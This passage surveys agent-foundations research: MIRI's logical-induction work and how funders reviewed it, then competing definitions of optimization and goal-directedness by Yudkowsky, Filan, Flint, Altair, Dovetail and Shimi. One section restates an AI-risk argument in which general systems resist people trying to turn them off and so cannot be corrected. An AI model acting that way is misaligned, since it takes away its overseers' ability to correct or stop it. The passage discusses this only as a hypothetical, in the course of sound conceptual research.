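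The same reviewer also pointed out that someone who has to act soon will use the program's answer at some early stage, with no assurance that it is close to the final one. The reviewer suspected that no algorithm could decide how close it was. All three conditions in the definition concern limits, so nothing in the first million stages can violate them. A program could assign probability 1 to 1 + 1 = 3 throughout those stages and still count as inductively coherent. If the definition is meant to describe a reasoner that people can rely on, this program is a counterexample, and a more damaging one than the example about the digit of π.

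The second outside reviewer asked for a natural example in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't. Soares conceded that the paper should have had one, and supplied it. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the counting numbers, has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent guesses. If each axiom had a probability of 0.9, the probability that the first hundred were all true would be about 0.00003, and the probability for the whole infinite set would be 0. A reasoner using such a method can't suppose that arithmetic is true in order to work out what follows. MIRI's program avoids this because a single short program can list all the axioms. This advantage seems to come from how MIRI's program works, since none of the three conditions mentions it.

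The adviser whose review Open Philanthropy published objected, more basically, that the definition aimed at eventual perfection when the goal was safety. A system can miss some class of patterns and still be safe if its estimates reflect its uncertainty. But the definition lets a system treat an unproved claim as certain as long as more computing would correct the mistake, so even a system that will eventually find every such pattern can be dangerous in the meantime. The adviser thought that studying a real system would easily yield stronger results. AlphaGo, the Go program, for instance, also has to keep its estimates consistent, since a position is winning if some move from it leads to another winning position.

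The adviser's main example of good research was double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way of training a system by reward, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers understood this fault and modified the algorithm to correct it. Soares agreed that this work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. Soares thought the real disagreement was over whether basic research could change how people build AI, and whether safety required such a change.

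Part of the problem was that the paper never mentions safety, so the adviser had to guess at the application and judged the definition by that guess. Shimi's advice to say what a definition is for would have helped, though the adviser might still have been unimpressed. The adviser found the paper better written than most, but rated it somewhere between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual".

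### A forecast of the verdict, and a grant

Before the reviews came in, the funder asked Soares to predict them. For outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, Soares gave 20% to "bad", 60% to "meh" and 20% to "good". He expected most of them to say that the paper was well written and correct, but that they couldn't tell whether the mathematics was hard or how it was relevant to the problem. The actual reviews were close to this prediction.

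Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's view that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about whether it had. For example, if a panel with little time would give a lukewarm verdict to 60% of good work and 60% of poor work, the verdict would be no evidence of quality. But Soares's forecast doesn't show that the two rates are equal, and a group whose work was poor could have made the same accurate forecast. The particular objections are more informative than the overall verdict because a reader can check them against the definition.

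Soares also said that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor its companion paper was very compelling alone, and that MIRI was interested in the clash between the simple methods for achieving the two abilities. He had thought of the two papers as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately. The adviser did notice the clash and called it perhaps the more interesting finding. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had also told the funder that progress at this stage consists mainly of conceptual clarity, and that even failed proposals contribute to it.

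After a day-long meeting with its advisers, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

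The funder nevertheless recommended $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Most of its reasons for the grant were unrelated to the quality of the definitions. MIRI had been early to explain the alignment problem, it brought people and unusual views into a small field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Another reason was doubt about the review itself, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

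### The logical induction criterion

MIRI published its fifth result, logical induction, in September 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and P_n(φ) is its price on day n. A slow theorem prover runs in the background and outputs a growing list of proved statements. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at each day's prices, based on the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

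Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The theorem prover announces the statement on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, going by the theorems announced so far, might be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so after n days the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars, which grows without limit. A trader *exploits* a market, as this one does, if the trader's net worth can rise without limit but can't fall without limit, counting every assignment of true and false that basic logic and the announced theorems still allow.

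The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A set of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

The idea comes from an old argument for the rules of probability. If a person's betting odds break the rules, a bookmaker can combine bets into a "Dutch book", which wins money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the person doesn't know can also win for certain, so the argument requires people to know all of mathematics. Considering only efficient strategies that make unlimited gains removes that requirement.

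Several properties that earlier writers had listed separately now follow from the one criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch proofs along these lines.

- *The probabilities settle down.* If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, earning 20 cents each time without end.
- *Theorems end up certain.* If the price of a proved theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents on each.
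- *The reasoner is ahead of the theorem prover.* Take a series of theorems that are easy to state but hard to prove, and suppose the nth keeps selling for less than 95 cents on day n. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and start again, never risking more than $1.

Frequencies work in much the same way. If "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could sell one share each day, collecting 20 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. The criterion thus provides both abilities that MIRI could not combine in April.

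These arguments leave out the technical restriction that a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. The restriction matters for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If they could switch abruptly, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, there is always some price in between at which a trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Each day, their program combines a larger set of traders into one and sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

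### How much the criterion explains

*Logical Induction* lists 17 requirements that writers have proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Its authors designed their program to meet only two: that it be computable, and that nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that it meets versions of ten more. One is calibration, meaning that claims given a probability of 30% turn out true about 30% of the time. Others are avoiding extreme probabilities without proof, and expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones. Many of the requirements are decades old, some dating to a 1950 work by I. J. Good, so MIRI can't have tailored those to suit its criterion.

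The new criterion explains much better why the familiar properties are the right ones, because it has its own motivation and the properties follow from it. The three conditions of inductive coherence look like things someone happened to want, and one of them is justified by its role in a single theorem. The new criterion is also more fruitful in Carnap's sense, and it fits the example of the digit of π.

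Logical induction fails three of the remaining requirements, and it is unclear whether it meets two others. One of the three is Haim Gaifman's 1964 proposal that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law should become certain of it. No computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can do this in every case. The requirements therefore contradict one another, and a reviewer who counted this failure against logical induction would be asking for something impossible.

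The other two failures are inefficiency and an inability to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision. Both match objections from the 2016 reviews, and the new criterion does little to meet them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and its guarantees still apply only in the long run. They prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it qualifies as a logical inductor, so a logical inductor can also be certain that 1 + 1 = 3 for its first million days.

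The criterion also depends on which traders it considers, much as Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information depends on what the observer can compute. If it considered only traders that never trade, every market would satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that run in polynomial time for mathematical convenience, and say that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Unlike Shannon's requirements for entropy, the criterion doesn't single out one answer, and two logical inductors can disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms don't settle.

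The least expected weakness is that the logical induction criterion describes what good reasoning achieves but explains little about the steps that lead there. MIRI wanted the theory to clarify those steps. Soares had told the funder that safe AI probably depends on people understanding how a system does its abstract reasoning. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

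### One enthusiastic review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the earlier grant. It had planned to wait longer before reassessing MIRI, but changed course mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, who had an outstanding reputation in the field. The funder had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

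Open Philanthropy also said that it would not normally make a grant of this size to a laboratory for that reason alone. It still valued MIRI's distinctive perspective, thoughtfulness and long history in the field. Because it had made several more grants in AI safety, it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but there was now a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

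That is a sensible way for a funder to reason, because when a project will probably fail but might be worth a great deal, one well-informed enthusiast can matter more than several indifferent reviewers. The review is harder to use as evidence about the definition itself. The announcement gives the reviewer's credentials but none of the reviewer's arguments, so outsiders can't tell whether the praise was for the criterion, the number of theorems or the skill of the proofs. The critical reviews of *Inductive Coherence* are more useful to anyone judging another definition, because they include reasons.

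### Judging a definition apart from its theory

One exchange in the online debate about the 2016 review is relevant to all the cases in this field. A participant thought it was unfair to compare MIRI's output to an unsupervised student's. In their view, the reviewers seemed to have measured how impressive the theorems were, but MIRI's real work was building a theory, which includes choosing what to define.

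One reviewer replied that they had cared a lot about theory-building. The objections to *Inductive Coherence* were about whether the definition made sense and whether the results meant anything, and had little to do with how hard the proofs were. The reviewer added that assessing a definition requires considering both its relevance to the original problem and how much theory people can build on it.

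The participant accepted the correction and mostly agreed, but doubted that a rich theory was the right thing to look for, because a good definition sometimes makes the answer to an important question obvious without one. By the end, the two differed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. The participant was willing to assume that MIRI had something valuable and was explaining it badly. The funder was more sceptical, and thought that if researchers can't say clearly why their work is valuable, it may have little value.

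Logical induction supports both of them to some extent. On its own, the rule that no efficient trader can exploit the prices is just another plausible condition, and the case for it rests on the ten properties that follow from it. But the ideas behind those properties are simple, and a few lines about buying low and selling high are enough to explain several of them, so a reviewer who counted difficulty as a merit would have undervalued them.

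The adviser asked about a system that has to act now. The properties that follow from the criterion all describe reasoning in the long run, so proving more of them would not have shown that the theory is relevant to such a system.

### Difficulty in graduate-student months

The funder's form gave two sample answers to the question about difficulty: that a graduate student could make comparable progress with about a month of work, or that only a few people in the field could do so in six months. Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave an estimate. The first left the question blank, and the second felt unable to judge.

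The reviewer of the paper on theorem provers estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research because practical AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems. So even in 2016, the funder could learn something about the authors' skill from a paper's difficulty, but little about the value of its results.

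Reviewers can also now infer less about skill from the theorems proved about a definition. When AI systems can prove major open conjectures, the number of months a student would need to prove a theorem is no longer a good measure of how scarce that theorem is. Authors can attach a long list of correct consequences to almost any definition, so a long list is less impressive.

Choosing what to define is a different kind of work. The reviewer of the theorem-prover paper thought a qualified person could finish the programming in well under a year, but called the conceptual decisions "the less predictable part". Months of graduate-student work were never a good measure of those decisions. A reviewer with access to a capable AI system could examine them more directly by asking the system for a program that meets all three conditions of inductive coherence but gives absurd answers about π, or for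 a rival definition with the same consequences. In 2016 such a search would have taken an expert's time, which may be why the reviewers mostly stated their suspicions without proving them.

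## Optimization as movement towards a small set of states

MIRI's definitions describe an ideal reasoner, whereas a definition of optimization has to classify things that already exist, such as trees, thermostats and trained networks. That makes it easier to criticize, because anyone can apply it to an object and check whether the result is absurd.

### Optimization measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a probability for each outcome if nothing were optimizing. Let q be the total probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that actually happened. The optimization power is then

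log₂(1/q) bits.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Reaching the best one scores 10 bits, because q, the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, is 1/1,024, or 2^-10. The 32nd best scores 5 bits, and the 512th best scores 1. Each further bit halves q.

The score depends only on the result. If a safe has 1,024 possible combinations, a burglar who tries them all and one who deduces the right one both score 10 bits. A commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of trials and seems to reflect mainly the size of the problem. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that effort is a separate quantity, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. Another commenter pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate bits in a single domain with intelligence, which he defined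 as efficient optimization across domains. Both replies are fair, but they narrow the concept the measure is meant to capture.

Yudkowsky also wanted to treat a high score as evidence of an optimizer, because luck is unlikely to produce one. A commenter pointed out that this inference can fail. Suppose an observer knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though luck would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score gives the probability of doing that well by luck, but the observer also needs to know how likely an optimizer was to produce that result.

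The ordering causes more trouble. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, perhaps some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer was that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens, even after counting the length of that statement. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is already as short as possible, so there is no need to add that the coin wants to.

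### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), wanted a definition that engineers could apply to a program's source code before running it, to help them catch what Hubinger and colleagues later called a mesa-optimizer. He considered definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity would be much lower without the system or if the system did something random. A bottle cap meets this description, because without it the water in the bottle would probably spill or evaporate. Filan credited the example to Abram Demski.

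Filan admitted that the cap wasn't a compelling counterexample to Yudkowsky's version, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". But he disliked relying on this, because he thought a program that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that its source code makes predictable, should still count as an optimizer. He therefore added another counterexample, his own liver, which is hard to describe simply. He would earn nothing without it, and it is hard to imagine any other behaviour of the liver that would leave him much richer, yet nobody would say that it optimizes his bank balance.

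One commenter proposed that the naive definition detects products of optimizers, such as the bottle cap and the liver, rather than optimizers themselves. Filan replied that Holiday Inns would not exist without the Earth's crust, but no hotel builder produced the crust. Another suggestion was to imagine a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. People trying to remove it would fail whatever they did, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. On this view, the range of obstacles something can overcome determines whether it is an optimizer.

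### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) based a four-part definition on that idea. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it acts on.

- The *configuration space* is the set of all arrangements the system could be in.
- The *target configuration set* is a set of arrangements that the system tends to move towards.
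- The *basin of attraction* is a larger set of arrangements. From any of them, the system tends to move towards the target set.
- *Robustness to perturbation* means that if something disturbs the system on the way, it still tends towards the same target set.

A system that meets these conditions is an *optimizing system*. It doesn't have to withstand every kind of disturbance, but the more kinds it can withstand, the more strongly it optimizes.

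| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | Example of a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball anywhere in the bowl | Ball at the bottom | A push; the ball rolls back | Yes, weakly |
| Program finding √2 | A range of guesses | Guess equal to √2 | Someone overwrites the guess; the program corrects it | Yes |
| Tree | Seed, sapling or damaged tree in good soil | Any full-grown tree | Someone cuts off a branch; the tree keeps growing | Yes |
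| Capped bottle | Water inside | Water inside | A water molecule gets out; it stays out | No |
| People building a house | Living builders with materials and a plan | House matching the plan | Someone removes a wall overnight; the builders replace it | Yes |

The program looks for a minimum of (x² − 2)² by repeatedly moving its guess x a short way downhill. With a step size of 0.05, each new guess is x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2). A first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching √2 ≈ 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.1 halfway through, the next step gives 1.274 and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would not recover from such a change. Flint wrote that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right for this function. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and at this step size a guess of 10 leads to −186 and then to ever larger numbers.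 The definition can accommodate these cases with a smaller basin.

Nearly everyone would agree with the verdicts on the program and the builders. People disagree about the tree. It doesn't search through options, so it fails the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, but Demski thought a definition should cover it. The ball is the worst fit because few people would say it optimizes anything, though Flint accepts it as the weak end of a scale. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot or reverse its goal.

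Flint used this definition to distinguish two further properties. *Duality* is the extent to which one part of a system optimizes another, as a robot does when it moves a vase. A tree has no such division. *Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells is enough to retarget the robot, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells, and no microscopic change will send the ball somewhere else.

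Flint declined to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He argued that a person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system and the liver is a necessary part of it, but that asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This removes the paradox but does not provide what Filan wanted, a way to inspect one component and decide whether it optimizes. When Filan later reviewed his own post, he still wanted a definition based on a system's internal mechanism. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one that avoided his counterexamples, and he thought the post had failed to start a fruitful public conversation.

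Flint's essay had a warmer reception. The LessWrong moderator who selected it for special attention praised the proposal's simplicity, its links to earlier work and its many examples. Several commenters called its definition of optimization the best they had seen, then looked for faults in it.

### How small is small?

A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory noticed that the essay defines an optimizing system three times, in slightly different words. Two versions require a *small* target set, while the main one requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The universe meets the main definition's size requirement, but its target set isn't small, because it drifts towards maximum disorder and nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that state. Flint concluded that the universe doesn't qualify, or is at best an extremely weak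 optimizing system. The reader thought a system that gets almost everything into its target set should count as a strong one.

Another commenter showed that the size of the basin is easy to inflate. Adding 30 imaginary switches to a system's description, all of which turn themselves off at the first step, multiplies the number of possible starting points by 2^30, about a billion, while the target set stays the same size. Similarly, a program that only sets a variable to zero seems to optimize more powerfully if the variable has room for more digits.

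In the discussion, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. A rock in a box would then score zero because the two sets are equal. But measuring size requires choosing a rule for counting arrangements. If every arrangement in the basin counts equally, the ratio gives Yudkowsky's bits again, with q equal to the target set's share of the basin. Flint had avoided Yudkowsky's default probabilities, but any measure of how much a system optimizes seems to bring them back. The commenter who invented the switches suggested using the simplest available description of the system, but doubted that two observers would always agree on which description is simplest.

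The Johns Hopkins reader also showed that whether something counts as an optimizing system can depend on the choice of target. Flint said that a satellite isn't one, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But thin air slows many satellites until they fall, so such a satellite resembles the ball in the bowl if the target is "a scorched pile of junk" on the ground. If the satellite has rockets that hold it in orbit, it optimizes for the orbit and the air is the disturbance, but if the target is still the junk, the rockets are the disturbance.

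The reader thought that the bottle cap didn't count as an optimizing system only because Flint had chosen a basin equal to the target set. This criticism is weaker, because the target and the laws of motion determine the basin. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies how states change over time, the basin is every state that leads to the target. Water outside an ordinary capped bottle doesn't get in, so the basin can't be larger than the target set. With the reader's imaginary one-way cap, which lets molecules in but not out, all the water in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle, and the system would optimize.

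A commenter also argued that, because the entropy (total disorder) of a closed system doesn't decrease, the target set in a complete description is never smaller than the basin. A mushroom growing in a sealed box would then be a counterexample to the definition, since it looks as much like an optimizer as a tree does. Flint had discussed the related problem that every closed system eventually decays, and suggested an external power source or a time limit, but neither solves the problem of the mushroom.

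Yudkowsky gave a better answer in 2008. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of disorder from the switch, but under the laws of physics that bit must go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so disorder has fallen in the part of the world people care about. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) develops a similar idea by dividing the world into an agent, the subsystem it optimizes, and the rest of the environment, which can absorb waste heat. This makes optimization compatible with physics, but someone still has to specify which part of the world matters when measuring it.

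### Optimizers that don't move towards a target

The definition also leaves out some things that seem to be optimizers. A program can find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by calculating the slope, 2(x − 3), setting it to zero and solving to get x = 3, without making a series of improving guesses. The critic who raised this objection argued that mathematicians usually state optimization problems without mentioning time, so it would be surprising if optimization itself required time.

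Flint found the case fascinating and asked why needing time was a defect. Another reader suggested treating the whole computer as the system, so that running the program is a path from one physical state to another. But then a program that writes 3 into the memory cell without solving anything would also count as optimization, because both programs leave the cell holding 3 whatever it held before.

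Flint's definition doesn't cover a network that identifies faces in a single pass, which seems right. For the same reason, it also wouldn't cover a network that produced a dangerous plan in a single pass until someone began carrying out the plan. The critic added that many algorithms repeatedly improve a solution only for parts of a problem and combine the results in some other way. If an AI system works like this, aligning the parts that visibly optimize may not align the whole system.

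Some goals also lack a suitable target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, always wants to go faster. An AI that only aims to keep a chess set in one position, and abandons that aim once anyone disturbs the pieces, has a target set equal to its basin, so the definition treats it like the bottle cap. Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to increase. Flint worried that every system would qualify if the preferences could be chosen freely, whereas the definition was meant to pick out systems that resume their course after a disturbance. After some discussion, Flint thought a version based on preferences might be possible if it also measured the degree of optimization.

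### The later review and a test of use

A later reviewer on LessWrong questioned what the definition adds, identifying it as the standard concept of an *attractor* from dynamical systems theory, a connection Flint had pointed out. On that reading, the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a perturbation will by definition move towards the target. Flint had also wondered whether the theory covers systems that settle in some respects but not others, and the reviewer replied that this is completely standard.

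The reviewer seems right about the mathematics, though for a definition this is only a mild criticism. Carnap wanted new concepts to connect with existing scientific ones, and a concept that already has a large body of theorems does so very well. But the essay's value then has to come from its applications, which the reviewer found poorly justified. The reviewer describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, "optimization risk" would also include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions. Flint had placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, but gave a tree as the example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent. The reviewer asked for an example that was an AI system and doubted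 that there was one.

Flint had partly conceded the point when someone asked about a black hole at the centre of a galaxy. Flint replied that the black hole does meet the definition, and that this shows the definition isn't yet a good account of agency.

The best early evidence for the definition's usefulness came from a commenter who tried to use it to rebuild the main arguments about AI risk. In this reconstruction, a *task* is an environment together with a target set. An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. It performs better if the system reaches the target set faster or withstands more disturbances, and it is more *general* if it solves more varied tasks. An AI system with at least human generality is an artificial general intelligence.

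The argument for risk is then short. Companies will build increasingly general systems because they are useful. These systems will withstand more and more disturbances, which could include people trying to turn them off. People may then be unable to correct a system whose target isn't quite what they wanted. The argument doesn't rely on desires, consciousness or an explicit objective, so Barnett's doubts about explicit objectives in the brain don't affect it. The commenter regarded this as an advantage.

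The commenter couldn't translate every concept. *Intent alignment* means that an AI system is trying to do what its operators want, and the definition can't express this because it deliberately leaves out trying. Flint suggested that an aligned AI is one that, when added to a person's surroundings, leaves the target set as it was and makes the system reach it faster or more reliably. Both agreed that this misses the spirit of intent alignment, which is about looking inside the AI to understand its goals. The reconstruction has another weakness at the start, where it limits itself to "interesting" tasks. Building a chair counts and arranging the air molecules in some particular way does not, but nothing in the definition separates the two.

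By May 2026, more than 80 posts and comments had linked to *The ground of optimization*. That is wide influence for a forum essay, but a link shows only that someone found the essay worth mentioning. The reconstruction is better evidence because it shows which arguments the definition can and can't support.

### Choosing the target afterwards

The word "interesting" hides the trivialization problem, which Alex Altair addresses in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, one of several unfinished essays that build on Yudkowsky's measure. If we watch any system until it stops and then choose an ordering that puts its final state at the top, no other state ranks as high, so q is tiny and the score is enormous. By this method, any sequence of 20 coin flips shows 20 bits of optimization.

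Flint's definition requires a system to reach the same target set from many starting points, which partly prevents people from choosing the target after seeing the result. Moving one billiard ball during play changes where all the balls come to rest, so nobody can claim afterwards that their final arrangement was the target. But a commenter noted that a metal bar heated unevenly in almost any way ends up at a uniform temperature. The bar easily meets the definition, as would many other objects that reach equilibrium when left alone.

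Altair's main repair comes from probability theory. All sequences of 20 flips of a fair coin are equally likely, yet 20 heads in a row convinces people that the coin isn't fair. If the prior probability is 0.999 that the coin is fair and 0.0001 that it always lands heads, then after 20 heads the odds are about 105 to 1 that the coin always lands heads rather than being fair, because a fair coin produces 20 heads only about once in a million tries.

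A random-looking sequence could also come from a coin rigged to always produce it, but there is no reason to single out that sequence beforehand from the 1,048,576 possible ones. If the 0.0001 is spread evenly over one rigged coin for each possible sequence, the odds stay at about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin after the flips. Similarly, a target that someone invents after the fact has such a low prior probability that reaching it is no evidence of optimization.

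Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to decide which targets deserve a higher prior. A very short program can produce twenty million heads or the first twenty million binary digits of π, but a typical random sequence has no program much shorter than itself. A system that moves into a state with a short description therefore calls for an explanation. Altair adds that if an optimizer contains a representation of its target, the representation must be much smaller than the whole system, since the optimizer is only part of that system.

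This test is close to Yudkowsky's rule that talk of wants must shorten the description, and it deals with invented targets. It is less successful at separating optimization from other kinds of order, because the metal bar's final temperature and the behaviour of the coin that always lands heads are also easy to describe. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the test also can't be a practical procedure for finding optimizers. In the draft, the argument that the test captures every computable target is only a note to be written up.

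Altair mentions two other checks, which work when a particular region of the system causes the optimization. An observer can test whether that region still pushes towards the same target in other environments, or look inside it for an explicit criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to the sensors. The second check is close to what Filan wanted. Both seem more promising for AI systems, since engineers can change a network's environment and examine its parts, but they add conditions that the general measure was meant to avoid.

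### An ordering or a utility function

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explores whether optimization might be like information, which people can measure in bits on one consistent scale in any setting. That would give optimization something like a True Name. The post compares several measures that use a default distribution for what would happen if nobody acted, and either an ordering or a utility function over outcomes.

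*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to compare optimizers once chance is involved. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A steady system always reaches the second best, while an erratic one reaches the best half the time and the third best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which optimizes more strongly. Yudkowsky's measure allows a comparison by converting ranks into bits, but the result depends on the default probabilities someone chooses for the outcomes. If all four are equally likely, the steady system scores 1 bit and the erratic one averages 1.21. If the probabilities, from best to worst, are 40%, 5%, 50% and 5%, the steady system scores 1.15 bits and the erratic one averages 0.70.

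Anyone defining optimization must also choose when to measure improvement. Requiring every step to be an improvement would exclude a system that accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later, but judging only the final state requires choosing when to stop. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* offers another of Altair's measures, "counterfactual optimization". According to the 2024 critique, using this measure to choose between agents amounts to picking a future moment and maximizing expected value then. The critique concludes that an ordering may not be a very useful foundation if measuring optimization always comes down to maximizing some number.

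### The search for an accepted definition

Altair now works on the problem at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* still starts from two orderings, one of states and one of time. A system optimizes if its states move up the state ordering as time passes. The paper accepts that comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually takes more structure, such as probabilities or a utility function. It starts with so little because a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to apply to real systems. But a theorem that also covers every ball in every bowl may reveal little about AI.

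Dovetail treats agents as a special, more dangerous kind of optimizing process and defines the general kind first. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimizers, though boring ones. It lists other difficult cases, including *ergodic* systems, whose paths eventually spread out over all the available states. The laws of physics often behave like this, so optimization may always be temporary.

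According to Dovetail's *Optimization*, researchers generally agree that optimization is a core concept in theoretical AI safety, but they don't agree on what it is, "either formally or intuitively". Yudkowsky uses "optimization power" to mean a number of bits, whereas *Optimization* uses it to mean bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. In *About this wiki*, Altair advises readers to take Dovetail's statements about optimization as opinion, since few claims about the field would satisfy most of its researchers without changes.

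Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says that its problems have no well-defined criteria for success. Dovetail hopes for definitions that researchers generally come to accept, and for methods that work on the problems that matter. Acceptance is a reasonable sign of quality when people have tried hard to break a definition, but in a small field it might also reflect shared habits. The disagreement about intuitions is a bigger problem, because testing whether a definition fits them requires clear cases. If researchers can't agree on whether a ball rolling into a valley optimizes, they can't use the ball to judge any definition until someone says what the definition is for. Filan could leave the ball out, because nobody needs to check it for a hidden search. Dovetail has a reason to include it, because it is the simplest system on which to try out a theorem.

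## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

Flint's definition can classify a system without specifying a goal for it. Many arguments about AI risk concern systems that pursue the wrong goal, so researchers also want to measure whether a system has a goal and how strongly it pursues that goal. Even a brick maximizes some utility function, so showing that a system does this isn't enough to show that it has a goal. Several attempts start instead from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

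### Shimi's four numbers

Adam Shimi proposed one such definition and later withdrew it. It covers a program that acts in many environments. A goal specifies a set of states to reach in each environment, and Shimi assigned every goal four numbers between 0 and 1.

- *Complexity* is higher for goals that take longer to describe.
- *Generalization* is how often the program reaches the goal from different starting points, with a deduction for goals that random movement would soon reach.
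- *Efficiency* is the number of steps the best policy needs, divided by the number the program takes.
- *Explainability* is how well the program's actions match the preferences of a system trained to reach the goal.

To exclude trivial goals, Shimi considered only goals with a shorter description than the program itself. This rules out the goal "reach whatever states this program reaches", because describing it would mean describing the program.

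Shimi called the numbers "sufficient statistics", meaning a summary that keeps all the information in the data relevant to some question. Wentworth objected that Shimi had given reasons to think the numbers were relevant, but none to think they captured everything relevant. He also asked why the formulas used maximums and averages when a logarithm or a weighted average looked just as reasonable.

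Shimi's formula for explainability was flawed because its measure of how well a goal explains behaviour depended on the numbers used to represent the goal, even when the preferences were the same. The formula subtracted the value of the chosen action from the value of the best available action, then divided by the best value. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the shortfall is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the shortfall to 2/100, or 0.02.

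Wentworth thought that if other formulas were equally plausible, Shimi hadn't yet understood the concept. He called the numbers proxies and expected them to fail under optimization pressure. Shimi agreed after a private conversation. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations, and said it is misleading to present one solution as *the* solution when there may be many. He had already admitted that he didn't know how to set two of the parameters.

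Another commenter asked what the numbers had to do with safety, since people build every AI system to pursue some goal of theirs. Shimi tentatively answered that a system might be more dangerous if it reached one goal far more reliably than any other.

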